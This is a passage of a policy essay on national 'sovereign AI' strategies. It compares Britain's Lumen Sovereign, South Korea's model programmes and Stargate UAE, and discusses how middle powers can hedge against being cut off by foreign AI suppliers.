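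American companies also profit from the demand for domestic AI. Nvidia sells chips to governments that want to depend less on American AI, and OpenAI offers to help countries build their own infrastructure. Song and colleagues call some of these offers "sovereignty as a service" and warn that local clouds and legal safeguards can make customers more dependent while appearing to give them control. There are commercial interests on the other side too. The Tony Blair Institute, which argues against full self-sufficiency, has received much of its money from Larry Ellison, a founder of the American cloud company Oracle. Technology industry associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have also lobbied against the strict European rules.

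None of this shows that the risk is imaginary. The Dutch and Ukrainian governments had their own worries, and the June order was real. Lobbying probably distorts governments' choice of remedy more than their view of the threat's size. Many companies profit when a government buys chips or pays for a national model, but few profit when it hires testers or writes contracts that make switching suppliers easier. Officials therefore hear much more about the expensive remedies.

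### Why some governments accept dependence

Song and colleagues argue that being unable to use the best AI is itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. A government that rejected American models for fear of losing access later would lose their benefits immediately. Its hospitals and tax offices would have weaker tools, and its cyber defenders might miss flaws that attackers with better models could find. The paper recommends keeping enough domestic computing for critical services and buying the rest from abroad.

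Chatham House considers complete independence in AI impossible even for the United States and China, because the supply chains cross so many borders. Carney warned that "a world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile and less sustainable", and argued that countries could share the cost of protecting themselves. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) gives Britain similar advice, and notes that friendly governments have already copied and adapted the code behind its gov.uk website.

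Some states rely on more than one foreign supplier. Singapore works with both American and Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia is paying for its own Arabic models while its government uses Huawei's cloud services. This protects them if one supplier refuses to serve them, but it means two foreign powers could have access to their data, and the United States or China may eventually ask them to choose.

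The United Arab Emirates has already largely chosen the United States over China. In return for access to advanced American computing, it accepted export controls and limits on its cooperation with China. It will host a huge data centre for OpenAI, but it needs continued American approval for the chips.

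## Does building domestic AI make a state safer?

A data centre at home gives a state little protection against being cut off if a foreign company supplies the chips, runs the machines and owns the model. The protection depends on how much would keep working, and for how long, after a supplier stopped cooperating. Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have chosen very different programmes, and a cutoff would affect each differently.

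### What governments spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That is almost $2 billion a day. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier project equals less than two days of this spending, and Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund equals less than half a day. The EU wants up to seven large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories, funded by up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. That €30 billion equals about 18 days of the companies' spending, and the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

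These comparisons understate the programmes' chances, because the American companies are building for customers all over the world. A state that wants one good model only has to pay to develop it, which Second Thoughts estimates would cost billions of dollars. South Korea could afford roughly one attempt, but Britain could not if it divides its fund among many start-ups, as it plans to.

### Britain's Lumen Sovereign

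The start-up Cosine is training Lumen Sovereign for defence, banking and other users that cannot send their data to a foreign company. Its partners include the British arms of France's Thales, Italy's Leonardo and Spain's Telefónica. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* noted that the partners had signed memoranda rather than contracts.

The government's main contribution is time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol on which it spent £225 million. "Access to Isambard enables the project, full stop," Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, said in NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Each start-up in the scheme can get up to a million hours of chip time. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the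 Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 70 times what a million hours would provide. Cosine may get more time than this, and it can specialise, but a million hours would be very little for training a frontier model.

Cosine aimed to have the model in use by the end of 2026. In late October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* described it as still in development, so nobody outside the project can yet judge how good it is.

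Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but the British supercomputer Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips. The promise is more reasonable if it means only that the finished model will run in British buildings on isolated networks. Nobody abroad could then switch it off, though Britain would still need foreign chips to train its successor.

### South Korea's two programmes

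South Korea's spending has produced more. In June 2025 its science ministry began a contest to build models that perform about 95% as well as the world's best. It lends the teams government-owned chips and eliminates some teams each round. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, for adapting foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*.

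The start-up Motif Technologies joined later. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reported that the ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif in August because its model did less well on usability and practical applications. Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain and share about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

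The best Korean model's score rose from 32 in January, when the world's best model had 51, to 47 in August, when the best had 63. These figures come from 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Korea had therefore gone from 63% of the leading score to 75%, a real improvement but well short of 95%. The 47 also belonged to the team that the ministry had just eliminated. (Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so Motif's score is not comparable with the 47 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had in November.)

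Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed. He later said it had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Both statements could be true if he meant public models the first time and restricted models the second.

The ministry now wants a separate frontier project, starting in March 2027 if parliament approves the budget. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies would have to match the government's investment.

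Nam says the aim is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. South Korea can already download those for free, so the new model would mainly be useful if Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs or hid something harmful in them. The chips are probably the more valuable purchase, since South Korea could use them to run any open-weight model.

### The Gulf's giant data centre

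G42, an AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The plan announced in 2025 was for one gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, including the chips.

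In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42. A full gigawatt of data center capacity could use several hundred thousand, so the government will have many more chances to refuse further sales.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls the UAE a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal, because the country used its money and energy to negotiate good terms. But those terms do not physically protect data centres, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that hosting American computing can make a country a target.

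### What would still run?

| | Lumen Sovereign | South Korea's models | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | British grid, partly imported gas | Korean grid, mostly imported fuel | Mostly domestic gas, plus nuclear and solar |
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, often with Korean memory | Nvidia |
| Data centre | University of Bristol | Korean operators | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate |
| Model | British, unfinished | Korean, open-weight | OpenAI's, closed |
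| Staff | British start-up | Korean companies | Largely the American operators' |
| If American suppliers refused | A finished model would keep running | Existing models would keep running | OpenAI's service could stop at once |

Britain and South Korea could keep using the chips they already had. If 5% failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77% would still work after five years. The greater loss would come from falling behind other countries, which would be buying faster chips in the meantime. South Korea also has some chip designers, including FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage, but a Taiwanese factory makes FuriosaAI's main AI chip.

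The UAE has the most computing power of the three but the least control over how it is used. It has its own open-weight models, called Falcon, and could try to run them in the data centre, but it would have to take over machines that foreign engineers had been operating, during a dispute with the country it relies on for defence. Stargate UAE makes the country richer and more useful to Washington, which may make refusal less likely, but it does little to help the UAE cope if refusal happens.

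In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani rate South Korea and the UAE as partially sovereign and Britain as only beginning to reduce its dependence. Their ratings cover whole countries and include energy, minerals and data, so a country can score well overall while its largest AI project still depends on one foreign government.

### Sovereignty from an American supplier

Stargate UAE is an extreme case of a common arrangement. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study (Meinhardt, Pava et al., July 2026), examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more control over AI. It found that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. For example, a government may gain control over where its data are stored but become more dependent on one company's chips or software.

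Nvidia offers complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, and Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. The buyer owns the machines, but its programmers write software for Nvidia's chips and would have to rewrite much of it to use another company's. Switching could get a government a better price, but the main alternatives, AMD and Intel, are also American, so its chips would still be subject to US export controls.

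OpenAI adapts its models to a country's language and can run them in local data centres, but the customer cannot inspect or change the underlying model. There were 18 such partnerships in June 2026, according to one study. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did with Stargate in Britain.

Cloud companies offer customers varying degrees of control. In the simplest version, the American company still runs everything, but the customer can hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that the US government could still issue one. France's S3NS offers more protection because Thales owns most of it and S3NS staff run Google's technology under French law. A government can also put a disconnected cloud in a secure building. If the American supplier stopped cooperating, it would probably keep running but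 gradually become less secure without updates.

Local AI companies do not fully free a state from dependence on foreign technology. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of them build on American chips, cloud services or models.

Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors is a consultant to Google. The main finding is more believable because it is unflattering to those companies, but the advice to accept some dependence serves their interests. The study relies on public information about what companies offer, so it cannot show how these systems would perform in a real cut-off.

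### Which dangers can a state protect itself against?

A supplier can hurt a customer without cutting it off. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes between a supplier that keeps raising prices, one that rations service when computing power is scarce, and one that stops supplying altogether. Building everything at home would be a very expensive response to a price rise.

The best protection against high prices is being able to switch suppliers. Chatham House calls this hedging and gives the example of Japan, which buys American chips and cloud services but also funds Japanese-language models. Hedging takes skilled staff who can make different systems work together. A government that buys from American, Chinese and European suppliers may also find that all three distrust it.

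Rationing is harder to deal with because a country can't store a model's answers the way it stores oil. Leicht suggests buying computing from data centres both at home and in places such as Norway and the Gulf. Brookings proposes that governments also buy chips together and keep a reserve. Stored chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a large reserve would be wasteful.

To prepare for a complete cut-off from foreign AI, Leicht recommends that a country keep a few secure systems for national security and a weaker domestic or allied developer as a fallback, while importing the best models for everything else. France's Mistral could be the fallback for several European countries. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the British government's science advisers recommended a similar mix in October. They wanted continued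 access to the most advanced systems and some domestic capability, perhaps including a publicly governed British model.

Open-weight models make a reserve much cheaper. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running one copy takes a server with about eight B200 chips, so the 1,000 chips that South Korea lends its teams could run about 125 copies, each serving many people at once. That might keep the most important ministries and hospitals working, though not the whole economy. They would need to test their software with the reserve model in advance, because otherwise it might not work in an emergency.

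### Making refusal less attractive

A state can also give its supplier reasons not to cut it off. Chatham House's "specialise" approach means becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. Britain has adopted this idea and wants to be a "keystone in the global AI architecture", in the words of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. A state that takes this approach has to guess which parts will matter in ten years, and then keep the companies that make them. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

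The UAE is an example of the paper's "align" approach, in which a state commits to one superpower in return for better access. This can make sense for a country that already depends on that superpower for its defence, but it offers little protection if the relationship deteriorates.

The remaining approach is to share the work with other countries. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their public purchasing to each other's AI, particularly in power grids, transport, health care and defence. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money available for the gigafactories. Firm orders would let companies borrow and invest, as airlines' early orders did for Airbus, and governments would not have to agree on new taxes or debt.

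However, most of that €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers. Brookings thinks a serious effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes could provide tens of billions. It also cites Gaia-X, a project to build a shared European cloud, as a warning. Gaia-X had many members and standards but little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

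WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that countries like Britain and Canada should concentrate on using AI, because a model near the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. This fits Ding's account of how great powers rise. Using AI widely protects a country from falling behind economically, but if the AI is foreign, losing access to it could do more damage because more of the economy would depend on it. A government that follows this advice therefore has even more need for systems that can switch models.

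### Europe's argument after the June suspension

European researchers proposed different remedies after the June suspension. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing, The Decoder reported. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin also wanted Europe to develop its own capable models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe needed several developers, because companies may stop publishing their models' parameters.

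Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not think Europe could build anything to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment and to back those contracts with credible trade threats.

Röttger is probably right about the frontier, at least for the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity to catch up. But a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company had to obey its own government. Continued access would therefore depend mostly on the trade threats. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on an expert workshop, warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, since the other side will then find new suppliers.

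Kutyniok and Röttger partly address different questions. Europe can realistically get frontier AI soon only through contracts and trade pressure. If that access failed, European models could keep essential services running. These backup models would not have to match Mythos, so they could cost much less than a frontier project. Cyber defence is the exception and may need a stronger model, because a weaker one may miss flaws that an attacker's model finds.

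### Waste and weaker public services

Leicht worries most that national champions fail slowly. A minister who has spent hundreds of millions on a national model has reason to wait another year before admitting that it will not catch up. South Korea is a partial counterexample. It announced a "complete overhaul" 14 months after its contest began, but it responded to the widening gap by proposing to spend much more.

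Governments may also require public services to use a domestic model so that it has customers. In a joking anecdote, Leicht describes French civil servants who start meetings by struggling with a home-grown video system, then give up and use the phone. A weak AI model in a hospital or tax office could do more harm than a poor video system. South Korea's rejection of Naver Cloud shows a related problem with requiring models to be trained from scratch. Such training gives a country experience that it may need later, but the requirement can exclude a more useful product. Even according to techUK's page promoting Lumen Sovereign, not every government application needs a sovereign model.

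Separate programmes also duplicate each other's work. If ten countries each spent $300 million on a general-purpose model, each model would have a tenth of the budget of a shared $3 billion one. Brookings complains that EU members still compete over where data centres will go and whose company will lead. Duplication can happen within a country too. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it was unclear how South Korea would divide the work between its two programmes. Some duplication is worth paying for, because one shared European model would leave everyone exposed if it failed, but that risk justifies two or three developers rather than 27.

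### Would more national programmes create a security dilemma?

One state's AI programme could frighten others into starting their own. There is little sign of this among middle powers so far, perhaps because their models are too weak to pose a threat. Japan, for example, has little to fear from a Korean model that trails free Chinese ones. The danger would grow if the programmes succeeded, because a state near the frontier would have powerful hacking tools and its neighbours could not tell from outside what its data centres were for.

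The United States might object to its allies building their own AI. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said that joining Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Brookings says Washington might respond to such a project by placing conditions on chip exports or applying pressure through its military alliances. A programme meant to protect a state from American refusal could therefore make refusal more likely, especially in the years before the programme was ready.

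The counterargument is that if more countries built capable AI, each state would have less power to coerce the others. A threat to cut off Canada is weaker if Canada can turn to a French or Korean developer, because the supplier would lose a customer and gain nothing. Canada would benefit without having paid to develop the alternative. South Korea's contest already provides some of this protection. In August its best entry ranked sixth in the world among open-weight models, which gave countries that trusted neither superpower a third option.

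This is a good argument for programmes that publish their models, but a weaker one for those that restrict them to domestic use. Publishing also gives the models to criminals and hostile states, which adds some danger. As long as new developers keep buying Nvidia's chips, they will reduce the power to withhold models far more than the power to withhold chips.
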